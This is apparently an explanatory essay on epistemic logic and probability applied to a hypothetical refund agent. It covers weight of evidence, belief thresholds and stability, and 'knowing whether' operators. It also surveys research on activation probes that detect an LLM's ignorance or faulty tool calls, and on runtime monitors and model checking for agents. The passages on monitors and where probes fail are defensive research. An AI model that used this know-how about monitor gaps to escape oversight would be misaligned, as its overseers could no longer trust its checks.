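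### A fallible "Yes" as evidence

Halpern and Pucella ask what one can learn from a knowledge algorithm that sometimes gives wrong answers. They treat its "Yes" as evidence and define the weight of that evidence for p as

w = Pr(Yes if p is true) ÷ [Pr(Yes if p is true) + Pr(Yes if p is false)]

In their example, Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. His algorithm tosses it once and answers "Yes, double-headed" if it lands heads. A double-headed coin gives "Yes" with probability 1 and a fair one with probability 1/2, so the weight of a "Yes" is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. If the coin lands tails, the weight for "double-headed" is 0. The main advantage of the definition is that Bob can calculate these weights without knowing how the coin was chosen.

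Now take a refund probe that answers "Yes" for 90% of items that are back and 5% of items that aren't. The weight of a "Yes" is 0.9 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947. It would be easy to read this as a 94.7% chance that the item is back, but the chance also depends on the prior probability π, the probability before anyone ran the probe:

probability after a "Yes" = wπ ÷ [wπ + (1 − w)(1 − π)]

With even prior odds (π = 0.5), this does equal 0.947. But among customers who ask for a refund within an hour of posting the parcel, perhaps only 2% of items are already back. Of 10,000 such requests, 200 are for items that are back, and the probe outputs "Yes" for 180 of them. It also outputs "Yes" for 490 of the other 9,800. The item is therefore back in only 180 of the 670 "Yes" cases, or about 27%.

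A shop that doesn't know the prior can calculate how high it must be for a "Yes" to make p probable enough. Halpern and Pucella describe an algorithm that outputs "Yes" with probability 0.999 when p is true and 0.001 when it is false. Its "Yes" makes p at least 90% probable as long as the prior is at least 1%. The refund probe is much weaker, so its "Yes" makes it 90% probable that an item is back only if at least a third of the items in such cases are back.

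Bob can also toss the coin again. After ten heads in a row, the weight for "double-headed" is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/1,024), or about 0.999. But rerunning a probe on the same activations adds no evidence, because it gives the same score each time.

Bob's algorithm is random, whereas the agent's local state determines the probe's answer. If that state is compatible with the item being either back or missing, the probe outputs "Yes" with probability 1 in both cases, so the weight is 1/2, which is no evidence either way. The agent learns nothing about the parcel from the "Yes", because the answer is a function of information it already has. The figure of 0.947 therefore applies only to a verifier who sees just the probe's answer and treats the choice of transcript as random.

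The error rate may also vary between situations. Halpern and Pucella calculate the weight for every combination of rates and call the smallest the lower weight of evidence. Suppose the probe wrongly outputs "Yes" for 5% of missing items in short conversations and 30% in long arguments, and correctly outputs "Yes" for 90% of returned items in both. The weight of a "Yes" is then 0.947 in short conversations and 0.75 in long arguments. A verifier who can't tell which kind of conversation produced the output should rely only on 0.75.

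### Twenty items and an empty parcel

The shop may need several facts at once. Suppose an order has 20 items, each with a 0.97 probability of being back. If the returns are independent, the probability that all 20 are back is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54. Code that approves a full refund because every item passed a threshold of 0.95 would be wrong for almost half of such orders.

*Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg, 2013) gives a lower bound that holds without independence. If each of k sentences has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the probability that all of them are true is at least 1 − kε. For the 20 items, this is 1 − 20 × 0.03 = 0.4. The true probability could be as high as 0.97, for example if the only possible error is a scanner fault that affects the whole order. To guarantee 0.95 for the order however the errors are related, the shop needs 0.9975 for each item.

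The same arithmetic is a problem for the Lockean thesis, a popular definition of belief under which it is rational to believe a sentence if its probability reaches some threshold. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) trace the thesis to the philosopher Richard Foley in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*. Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that beliefs formed this way can be jointly inconsistent. Suppose 34 sealed parcels have arrived and exactly one is empty. Each parcel has a 33/34 chance of containing its item, which is just above 0.97. With a threshold of 0.97, the shop believes that every parcel contains its item and also that one parcel is empty.

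Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, since a larger batch of parcels brings it back. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a sentence only if it is more probable than every sentence that conflicts with it. But Kyburg points out that if each ticket in a lottery has a slightly different chance, this rule lets us eliminate tickets one by one, starting with the least likely to win, until we accept that the most likely ticket will win, even though that may be very improbable.

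Kyburg would keep the threshold and give up closure under multiple premises. Whatever follows from one accepted sentence is at least as probable as that sentence, so the shop can accept it too. A conclusion from three sentences, each accepted at 0.97, has a probability of at least 0.91. The shop would need at least 34 premises at this level to derive a contradiction, and few refund decisions use that many. If the shop paid all 34 customers, it would make one wrong payment, which its 97% target already allows.

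Some thresholds do give closure. Consider four worlds:

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Item on the shelf, undamaged | 0.60 |
| Item on the shelf, damaged | 0.30 |
| Item with the customer, undamaged | 0.06 |
| Item with the customer, damaged | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the shop accepts "The item is on the shelf" (0.90) and "The item is undamaged" (0.66), but not their conjunction (0.60). With a threshold of 0.90, it accepts only "The item is on the shelf" and whatever follows from it. Flaminio and colleagues prove that the accepted sentences are closed under logical consequence exactly when there is a strongest accepted sentence and each world where it is true is more probable than all the worlds where it is false combined. The second threshold meets this condition because the less probable shelf world has probability 0.30, while the two customer worlds total 0.10. If the strongest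 accepted sentence is true in n worlds, its probability must be above n/(n + 1), so closure is harder to achieve when the shop distinguishes many possibilities.

### Beliefs that survive new information

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory offers a reason to care about this condition. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, defines a proposition H as stable for a threshold t of at least 1/2 if

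Pr(H | E) > t for every E that is compatible with H and has positive probability.

A proposition H is stable if no evidence can lower its probability to the threshold without ruling H out. On one version of Leitgeb's theory, an agent should believe the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it.

For the four worlds above, the worst news for "The item is on the shelf" is that the item is either damaged and on the shelf or still with the customer. This lowers the sentence's probability from 0.90 to 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, so the belief is stable for t = 0.7 but not for t = 0.8. For t = 1/2, stability is the condition that Flaminio and colleagues use for closure.

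Requiring stability avoids the lottery paradox because fewer beliefs qualify for acceptance. If the shop learns that the empty parcel is number 17 or number 18, the probability that number 17 contains its item falls to 1/2, so the belief that it does was not stable. The same is true of every other parcel. A shop that issues refunds only on stable beliefs would refund none of the 34 customers until someone opened the parcels.

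Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, object that stability excludes ordinary beliefs. If someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, it seems reasonable to believe that this will take at most seven flips, since the probability is over 99%. But after six tails, the belief depends on the next flip and its probability is only 1/2, so it isn't stable. Biasing the coin towards heads would make the belief stable only if the chance of heads on each flip were above the threshold, and that would also justify believing at the start that the first flip will land heads. The only nontrivial belief about the number of flips that stability allows is therefore that there will be just one.

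Goodman and Salow keep both closure and a threshold by making belief relative to a question. The agent lists the possible answers from most to least probable, stops once their total probability reaches the threshold, and believes that the right answer is on the list. Equally probable answers go on the list together. If the question is "Which parcel is empty?", all 34 answers are on the list, and the shop believes nothing about parcel 17. If it is "Is parcel 17 empty?", "no" reaches a threshold of 0.97 by itself, so the shop believes that parcel 17 contains its item. This approach suits a rule about one customer's refund, but the specification must then state the question as well as the threshold.

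Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models. Their probe divides its score for each statement among "true", "false" and "neither", and they count the statement as a belief if "true" gets the largest share. The threshold t is the smallest such share among the model's beliefs on that subject, so it can be as low as about a third. They estimate the probability of P given x by running a probe on the sentence "Given x, P." The graded stability of P is then

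γ(P) = number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t ÷ number of x

where x ranges over the other statements that the model does not disbelieve. Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, whereas a belief that survives 88 of 100 such statements has a graded stability of 0.88.

Across 12 models, the typical average was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical treatments. A belief's score explained less than half of the variation in its stability. To test whether stability affects behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar scores and had a user challenge the model about each one three times. The model's support for the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. The measure counts increases in support as movement, as well as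 decreases.

For the refund agent, this suggests that a customer may be able to talk the agent out of its view more easily in one case than in another, even if both score 0.95. A stable belief can still be false, as when the agent holds on to a false return record through every objection. Dies and colleagues make the same point about incorrect judgments in general. They describe their probe's probabilities as estimates from the model's representations, not direct observations of its credence. Less than 0.25% of the pairs they measured were exactly coherent, though the rest usually needed only small changes to become so.

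### From a score to an answer

For a refund rule, the shop should probably use the probability of truth, because it can check the shelf. It then has to calibrate the scores, choose a cut-off, decide what to do with doubtful cases, and test the result.

**Calibration.** A probe is calibrated if, among the cases it scores at about 0.95, the item is back in about 95%. A probe can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical statements in several registers, or styles of writing. The probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones well, but the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers a and c and replaces each score s with σ(as + c), reduced the gap to 0.135. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can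 fit any curve that never goes down, but it reduced the gap only to 0.234, probably because there was too little data. Even after Platt scaling, the gap was above the usual standard of 0.05 for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and register.

The probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* do better. They were trained on simple statements and gave calibrated probabilities on question-answering tasks, although adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes improved accuracy and worsened calibration. But calibration holds only for a given mix of cases. If the shop calibrates on requests where half the items are back, its scores will be far too high for parcels that customers posted an hour ago, so it should calibrate each group separately.

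**The cut-off.** Common choices ignore the consequences of mistakes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses 0.5 for its probes and, for other methods, the cut-off that maximises Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a cut-off of 0.5 accepted about 80% of the answers sampled from a model, and only 64% of the accepted answers were correct. This can happen even with good calibration, because an answer scoring just above 0.5 is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Youden's cut-off can also be unstable. For one of the medical models, it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across registers.

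The shop can derive a cut-off from its costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs £40 and wrongly withholding one costs £2 in complaints. If the item is back with probability q, the expected cost is 40(1 − q) for refunding and 2q for refusing, so refunding is cheaper when q is above 40 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.95. Similarly, for Kyburg, acceptance depends on costs. If the ratio of costs to benefits stays within 3 to 1 in either direction, a probability of 0.75 justifies the same actions as certainty.

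The same calculation gives a very different result for a duty. If missing a breach costs £10,000 and a needless report costs £50, the security agent should report whenever the probability of a breach is above 50 ÷ 10,050, or about 0.005.

**The "cannot tell" band.** The shop can also ask the warehouse to look for the parcel. Suppose this costs £1 and always gives the right answer.

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
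|---|---|---|
| Refund now | 40(1 − q) | q is above 0.975 |
| Ask the warehouse | 1 | q is between 0.5 and 0.975 |
| Refuse for now | 2q | q is below 0.5 |

Only a score in the top range should count as a "Yes" and make "X returned" true. In the middle range, the probe should return "?" and the shop should check. A cheaper check would widen the middle range, and a slow or unreliable one would narrow it.

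**The error bound.** The shop then needs cases that it didn't use to train the probe, calibrate it or choose the cut-off. As with the probe's earlier test set, 299 independent cases without an error are just enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the probe makes one error, the shop needs 473 cases to show the same. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 cases without an error.

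If the 299 cases are all missing items, the test limits how often the probe outputs "Yes" for a missing item, not the share of "Yes" answers that are wrong. For the customers who had just posted their parcels, a rate of 1% would still give 98 wrong "Yes" answers for every 180 right ones, so about a third would be wrong. To limit that share, the shop should instead draw 299 requests at random from those where the probe output "Yes" and check the shelf for each.

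The cases also have to be independent, and 299 messages about one faulty scanner are closer to a single case. Repeated testing weakens the bound. If the shop tries ten unrelated probes that each have a 1% error rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes the test with no errors. The bound may also no longer hold if conditions change after deployment.

### Why the threshold does not make knowledge factive

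However carefully the shop sets its threshold, any value below 1 fails to guarantee factivity. Suppose the agent has the same local state at 100 equally likely points, and the item is back at 97 of them. K⁰·⁹⁷ returned is then true at all 100 points, including the three where the item is missing. The probe can't single out those three, because the agent's activations are the same at every point. Raising the threshold to 0.98 excludes this state, but not one where the item is back at 99 points out of 100. The same problem can arise at any threshold below 1, with a state where the probability that the item is back is at least the threshold but less than 1.

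Only a probability of exactly 1 avoids this. If the measure gives every accessible point some positive probability, p has probability 1 only when it is true at all of them, which is the truth clause for K. Halpern and Pucella prove a similar result for evidence, that a lower weight of 1 guarantees that p is true. For the refund probe, a "Yes" has a weight of 1 only if the probe never outputs "Yes" for a missing item. No finite sample can establish that, since 2,995 cases without an error are compatible with a small error rate.

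The shop could instead add truth to the definition, so that the agent knows the item was returned when K⁰·⁹⁵ returned and returned are both true. This operator is factive, but evaluating it before a refund requires someone to check the shelf, which would prevent a wrong payment without the probe. The definition is more useful in an audit. If an auditor later finds that the item never came back, the agent did not know that it had, even if the sentence scored 0.99.

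## Expressing that the agent knows what it does not know

All the rules so far depend on what the agent knows. The shop also wants a rule for when the agent doesn't know: "If you do not know whether the item was returned, ask the warehouse." To follow this rule, the agent seems to need a way to notice that it doesn't know, which is harder to establish than the fact that it doesn't know.

### Knowing whether

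Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch (2013), in *Knowing Whether*, study an operator Kw for "the agent knows whether". It means that the agent knows the sentence is true or knows that it is false:

Kw p = K p ∨ K ¬p

The agent is ignorant whether p when Kw p is false, which is to say when ¬K p and ¬K ¬p are both true. Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, trace this form to Hintikka's 1962 book. The rule could then have any of three triggers:

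| Trigger | Formula | A reliable record reads "not returned" | The agent has looked nothing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not know that the item is back | ¬K returned | True | True |
| It does not know whether the item is back | ¬Kw returned | False | True |
| It knows that it does not know whether | K ¬Kw returned | False | True, if negative introspection holds |

The first trigger is too broad because the agent would ask about items it already knows are missing. The second trigger matches the rule.

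If K is factive, K p is equivalent to p ∧ Kw p, so the agent knows the item is back exactly when the item is back and the agent knows whether it is. But Fan and colleagues point out that Kw, unlike K, is not closed under implication. Suppose the agent knows that the item was not returned. It then knows that "if the item was returned, it is undamaged" is true, since the "if" part is false. So it knows whether the item was returned and whether the conditional holds, but it may not know whether the item is damaged. If a shop's readout for Kw is positive for p and for "if p then q", the shop therefore can't conclude that the agent knows whether q.

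The operator is also useful when there are several agents. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) gives the example of an agent that doesn't know whether p but knows whether someone else does. A coordinator in that position can't say where the item is, but it can tell whether asking the dock agent would help.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, add another form of ignorance, failing to grasp what a sentence is about. Suppose that in every possible world an item in the warehouse counts as "cleared" exactly when it is back, but nobody has told the agent what "cleared" means. Under the standard definition, an agent that knows whether the item is back also knows whether it is cleared, but under Kubyshkina and Petrolo's definition this agent does not.

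### Ignorant and confident

Negative introspection and factivity together make being ignorant equivalent to knowing that one is ignorant. By negative introspection, ¬K p implies K ¬K p, and by factivity, K ¬K p implies ¬K p. The same holds for Kw. If the agent does not know whether p, negative introspection gives K ¬K p and K ¬K ¬p, which together are equivalent to K ¬Kw p. The second and third triggers in the table are therefore equivalent under S5.

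This causes trouble when an agent is wrong but certain. *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* presents an argument by Wolfgang Lenzen, in which B p means that the agent is certain of p. The argument's assumptions are that an agent believes whatever it knows, that an agent certain of p is certain that it knows p, and that no agent believes both a sentence and its negation. Suppose the database wrongly shows "returned" and the agent is certain that the item is back.

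1. The agent is certain that it knows the item is back: B K returned.
2. The item is missing, so by factivity the agent does not know that it is back: ¬K returned.
3. By negative introspection, the agent knows this: K ¬K returned.
4. Whatever it knows it believes, so B ¬K returned, which contradicts the first step.

*On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* likewise concludes that such an agent could not know that she did not know without having inconsistent beliefs.

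One of the assumptions must be given up. Computer scientists define K by sameness of local state, which drops the assumption that an agent believes whatever it knows. The agent's state is the same in Back and Error, so its information implies that it does not know where the item is, even though it is certain that it knows. K ¬Kw returned is therefore true, but the agent has no inclination to ask.

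The other option is to drop negative introspection, as in the earlier model where Error has access only to Back and Back has access only to itself. The agent is then ignorant in Error and knows in Back. If ¬Kw triggers the duty to ask, the agent has to ask in Error but not in Back. Because its state is the same in both worlds, it can be sure of doing its duty only by asking every time it reads "returned". If K ¬Kw triggers the duty instead, the agent doesn't have to ask in either world, so the rule allows the confident mistake that the shop most wants to prevent.

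Kubyshkina and Petrolo call this condition disbelieving ignorance. An agent is disbelievingly ignorant of p when p is true in the actual world but false in every other accessible world. In Error, the agent is disbelievingly ignorant that the item is still with the customer. A shop could not use this definition as it stands, because it can also apply to an agent that knows p. In Back, the agent knows the item is back and no other world is accessible, so it trivially counts as disbelievingly ignorant that the item is back. Also requiring ¬K p fixes this.

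### When the shop can do without an ignorance probe

The shop's existing readout X may be enough. Suppose X is sound for both "The item was returned" and "The item was not returned". Then X answers "Yes" to either sentence only when the agent knows whether the item is back. If the agent asks whenever X answers "Yes" to neither, it will ask every time it doesn't know, which fulfils the duty.

So the dangerous error for this duty is to credit the agent with knowledge it lacks. The same is true of the permission to refund, but not of the duty to report a breach. Since X can miss knowledge that the agent has, relying on it leads to some needless questions.

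The weak point is again the false record, where an imperfect X outputs "Yes" and nobody asks. A separate probe for ignorance would help if it flagged those cases, which depends largely on the labels used to train it.

### Four things an uncertainty probe can learn

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes two of the standard measures, both from a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, after it has answered. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability, estimated before the model answers, that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output of the model to produce P(IK), while Moon asks the model for it. Later probes also use other labels.

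| What the labels record | What a low score would suggest about the refund agent | What the probe could ground |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | Its answer about the return is probably wrong | The absence of true belief |
| Whether the question is answerable | Its context does not settle where the item is | ¬Kw in the information sense, if the unanswerable examples lack information |
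| Whether the entity is familiar | It does not recognise the order or the product | A failure to grasp the topic |
| Whether the model can manage without a tool | It would get the answer wrong unaided | ¬X, where X stands for what the model itself can work out |

When a question has only two possible answers, correctness is a poor label for whether the agent knows which is true. An agent that always says "yes" without looking anything up is right whenever the item is back, and labeling by correctness then counts its guess as knowledge.

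The last row differs from K because an agent can know the factors of 8,633 under K and still need a calculator to find them.

### Answerable is not the same as known

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared the first two labels on the same questions. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered up to 300 questions each, half of which had no determinate answer. Wagner then sorted the questions into those the model got right, those it got wrong and those nobody could answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the average scores, in standardised units, were:

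| Score | Right | Wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for answerability | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |
| Confidence in the output | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |

The probe hardly distinguishes questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the refund agent misreads a good record, the question is still answerable, so such a probe would probably not flag the error. The model's confidence in its output has the opposite weakness, because it is similar for wrong answers to answerable questions and for answers to unanswerable ones.

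Across the five models, the probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for classifiers trained on output confidence. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.87, because the two kinds of question came from different sources.

Wagner therefore ran a second test on questions from Reddit users, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. For example, a customer who asks "When will I get the refund for the item I returned?" presupposes the return. The word-counting classifier fell to 0.59, the probes to between 0.69 and 0.73, and output confidence to between 0.50 and 0.58. The activations still carry more information about false presuppositions than the output does, but much less than the first test suggested.

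A third test kept the wording of the question fixed and changed only the entity. For questions about capital cities, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B detected unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.802, against 0.522 for the uncertainty in the model's output. The probe ranks the cases well but has no certified limit on its errors. Wagner certified such a limit on Gemma 2 2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many separate features). Pooling questions about capitals and official languages gave one error in 51 groups of answered questions, for an upper bound of 7.4% at 90% confidence. Wagner chose that pair after seeing that the model's judgments about currencies were unreliable, and says that the certificate is conditional on this choice.

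The features detected unknown currencies perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but could not reliably tell true statements about currencies from false ones. Features that detect ignorance well can therefore still be poor at separating true from false statements about whatever they don't flag as unknown.

If only the entity changes, the probe may be detecting only whether the model recognises the entity. Wagner partly addresses this with 30 groups matched for population, where prominence was uninformative and the AUROC was still 0.96. Familiarity would not help the shop anyway, because all order numbers are equally unfamiliar.

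### Missing information in a conversation

The refund agent mostly lacks facts that somebody at the warehouse could check but that its context doesn't contain. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for this kind of gap also work for other kinds. They used six models and three types of unanswerable question: maths problems with a missing quantity, questions about a passage that omits the answer, and questions that nobody can answer.

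Probes transferred well between two datasets of the same sort, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 for maths and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages. Probes trained on one set of questions that nobody can answer were nearly perfect on their own dataset but scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on a set of maths problems. In some models this gap shrank or vanished when Kamiński and colleagues removed cues from wording or read a different layer, so they don't conclude that the model represents the two kinds of question separately. The safe course for the shop is to train on transcripts with missing records. It could create these by swapping in the record of a different order, much as one of the passage datasets replaces the paragraph that holds the answer with a similar one that doesn't.

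Conversations were harder. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one requirement at a time, and tested whether a probe could detect the turn at which the model has enough information for the task. In three of the four models they tested, probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and later layers, so some ranked the turns backwards. These probes classified the information as sufficient too early in 74–98% of conversations, usually by one or two turns. An agent that relied on one would stop asking questions too soon. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but this was no better than a classifier that counts words in the user's messages.

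### Whether a tool is needed

Asking the warehouse is a tool call, so the shop might prefer a probe that predicts when a tool is necessary. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt tasks without tools and labelled each task by whether the model failed. A linear probe on the last prompt token, trained on 900 tasks, predicted failure on 2,250 others with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. They then used the probe's predictions to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

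This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. The hard tasks include arithmetic on numbers in the trillions and facts about invented places, and much of the signal could therefore come from how the task looks. The AUROC stays at 0.83 or above within each difficulty level, which suggests that the signal is more than a crude split between easy and hard tasks, but each level still mixes 15 types of task.

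Sun and colleagues also point to two Llama models whose accuracy fell sharply when they had to reason before acting, although the probe still worked. They interpret this as knowledge the models could not express. But these models wrote that they intended to call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, which looks more like a formatting problem than hidden knowledge.

### Does the agent have access to its own ignorance?

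A verifier's probe that predicts an agent's errors detects a correlate of the agent's ignorance, which the agent itself may or may not be able to use, just as a blood test can show that a patient is ill while the patient feels well. The formal K does not distinguish correlates the agent can use from those it cannot, because it counts everything a monitor can know from the activations alone as the agent's knowledge, including the fact that the agent is ignorant.

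"Introspective" should mean something stronger. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, cites a definition from a 2025 paper by Lindsey, on which introspective awareness requires self-reports that are accurate and causally grounded in the state they describe. At least three findings would support a claim of this kind about the refund agent:

- Changing the internal signal changes whether the agent asks, and also what it says when someone asks if it knows.
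- The agent's reports predict its own mistakes better than another model's predictions do, or those of a classifier that reads the same text. Otherwise the agent may only be judging that the question looks hard.
- Its reports follow what it knows when the text stays the same. The shop could train one copy of the model on its 30-day limit and another on text that mentions a limit without giving the number. Asked whether they know the limit, the two copies should answer differently.

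There is some evidence of the first kind. Wagner describes work by Slobodkin and colleagues, who erased the part of the activations that encodes answerability, and by Lavi and colleagues, who made models abstain by steering along a direction that encodes it. Kirin mentions a circuit that separates familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. These results suggest that models use something related to ignorance, but answerability and familiarity are not the same as what the agent knows, as the table of labels showed.

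The results on the second test are weak. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its own estimated chance of being right was high enough. The model chose which questions to answer no better than a copy trained on another model's estimates, so Moon concludes that it had learned which questions are difficult in general rather than acquiring self-knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own estimates than with another model's, but that result comes from a single training run.

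Kirin studies a small model that passes each token through its layers four times. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, a probe predicted correctness on logic problems with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a second set of questions, the probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs. Both answers in a pair were to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed, so the probe detects more than difficulty. However, a language model trained to read the same text did about as well, and Kirin's attempts to improve the model's answers with the signal all failed. Kirin states that the study does not show that the model uses this information.

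Models' statements about their own limits are also unreliable. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to say whether a question lacked information or exceeded their abilities. The difference matters when an agent must choose between asking the customer and using a tool. On questions requiring factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at recognising faulty questions and 29.0 at recognising its own limits. Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0.

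Frequent asking also doesn't show that an agent is tracking its ignorance. Moon told 12 versions of four small models to abstain unless their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A shop that adds "ask if unsure" to its prompt should therefore compare how often the agent asks when the record is present and when it is missing, rather than rely on a rise in the total.

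Wagner found the same problem with false presuppositions. When prompted to point out false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of the questions that contained one, but also 57% of those that didn't. When a probe decided which questions got that prompt, the figures fell to 42% and 14%. Wagner says this roughly triples precision, but with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of challenges that are correct rises from 56% to 75%. The model's activations contained information that it did not use when told to look for false assumptions, and an outside monitor could supply that information.

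For now, the shop should use the monitor to determine when the agent asks, and write ¬Kw rather than K ¬Kw into the rule, so that confident mistakes still count as violations. But asking at the right moment may not be enough. Kamiński and colleagues used a probe to make models ask for missing details. The models completed nearly as many tasks as when the true labels were used to determine when to ask, but not reliably more than with no probe. Most of the remaining failures came from what the models did with the reply.

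## Checking the requirement and stating the guarantee

A monitor that decides when the agent may refund, or must ask, checks the requirement while the agent runs. The shop could also check it on a model of the system before deployment, or go through the transcripts afterwards. Dantas and colleagues sort existing checks on agents by the same three moments. They support different claims:

| Check | What it covers | What it relies on | What the shop can claim |
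|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking, before deployment | Every reachable point of a model | The model, including its rule for when the probe outputs "Yes" | If the model is right, no refund breaks the rule |
| Runtime monitor, at each refund call | The calls the agent makes | Tests on a sample of similar calls | Errors are rare among calls like those in the sample |
| Audit, afterwards | Stored transcripts | Complete records and a later look at the shelf | How many past refunds were for missing items |

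### Every point of a model

MCK, from the University of New South Wales, and MCMAS, from Imperial College London, are model checkers for formulas that contain K. Their input describes the environment, the actions open to each agent in each state, how those actions change the state, what each agent can observe, and the formulas to check. MCMAS derives accessibility from an agent's own variables plus any environment variables the modeller lets it observe. One careless line can therefore decide the result. If the modeller lists the returns database as observable, the agent counts as knowing what a record says without opening it. MCK also lets the modeller choose how much the agent remembers, and the University of New South Wales' *Model Checking Knowledge* page lists the options, from the current observation alone to perfect recall. (Perfect recall can be very expensive to check, so the model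 has to be small.)

Neither program reads activations, so the shop has to add the probe to the model as a variable x, which is true when the probe outputs "Yes". This resembles an early method that Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Logic Column 19*, mention, which replaces knowledge formulas with conditions on an agent's own state so that an ordinary temporal model checker can do the work. The replacement is valid only if the two agree. Al-Bataineh uses MCK to check this for database protocols, and the version for the refund agent would be

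G(at_refund → (x ↔ K returned))

where at_refund is true just before the agent opens the refund call and ↔ means "exactly when". For soundness, x → K returned is enough.

Putting x in the program also avoids a circular dependency. What the agent knows depends on which runs are possible, the possible runs depend on what the agent does, and under the refund rule what it does depends on what it knows. With x in place of K, the checker can generate the runs and then evaluate K on them.

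A small model might have two places for the item, two database entries, three contexts (no record, "returned" and "not returned") and two values of x, which makes at most 24 combinations. Suppose the entries are always right and the modeller specifies that x is true only when the context is "returned". The checker goes through every reachable combination and confirms soundness. If the modeller also lets x be true when the context is "not returned", the checker produces a run in which the item is with the customer and x is true.

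Even if the probe makes no errors on a few hundred transcripts, the test does not show which of these models describes it. A proof from the first model therefore shows only that the rule holds if the probe is right in every context, including those nobody sampled. The modeller could instead give x a small probability of error, but that probability would be estimated from the sample, and the conclusion would be no more certain than the estimate.

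Verifying the network itself would be better, and researchers can do this for small networks. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies agents built from feed-forward and recurrent networks in simple simulated environments. One of its tools is bound propagation, which follows a whole range of inputs through a network at once. Suppose the earlier probe has d = (1, 0.5) and b = −1, the first activation lies between 1 and 2, and the second lies between 0 and 1. Then d·h + b lies between 0 and 1.5, which shows without sampling that the score is at least 0.5 for every activation in the range. If the bounds are too loose to settle a question, the verifier can split the range into smaller pieces and try again.

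Hosseini and colleagues can also check properties with no time limit. They search for a violating run that ends in a loop, or for a set of safe states that the system never leaves. But their requirements are in linear temporal logic, which has no knowledge operator K, and their agents are far smaller than a language model. A linear probe would add very little to the verification work because it is a single weighted sum, but the transformer that computes its input would be difficult to verify.

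### A probe at the refund call

A runtime monitor runs the transformer instead of modelling it. The scaffold pauses the agent just before the refund call, computes the probe's score, and then allows the call, asks the warehouse or refuses. The shop can then make a statistical claim, for example that, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the refunds the monitor allows are for missing items. This claim holds for the kind of requests the shop sampled and does not certify any particular refund.

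In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave each of 18 models 750 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They sorted the responses into correct tool calls and six kinds of error, such as a missing argument, an invented tool or a wrong value. They then dropped the four models that made the most errors and trained linear probes on the other 14 to separate correct from incorrect calls. The probes read the last token of the finished call, before the call would have run.

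Probes on most models had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. The average was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. Probes worked best at the middle and later layers. Those trained on some kinds of error and tested on others scored above 0.75 in many models, so they detected more than one kind of error.

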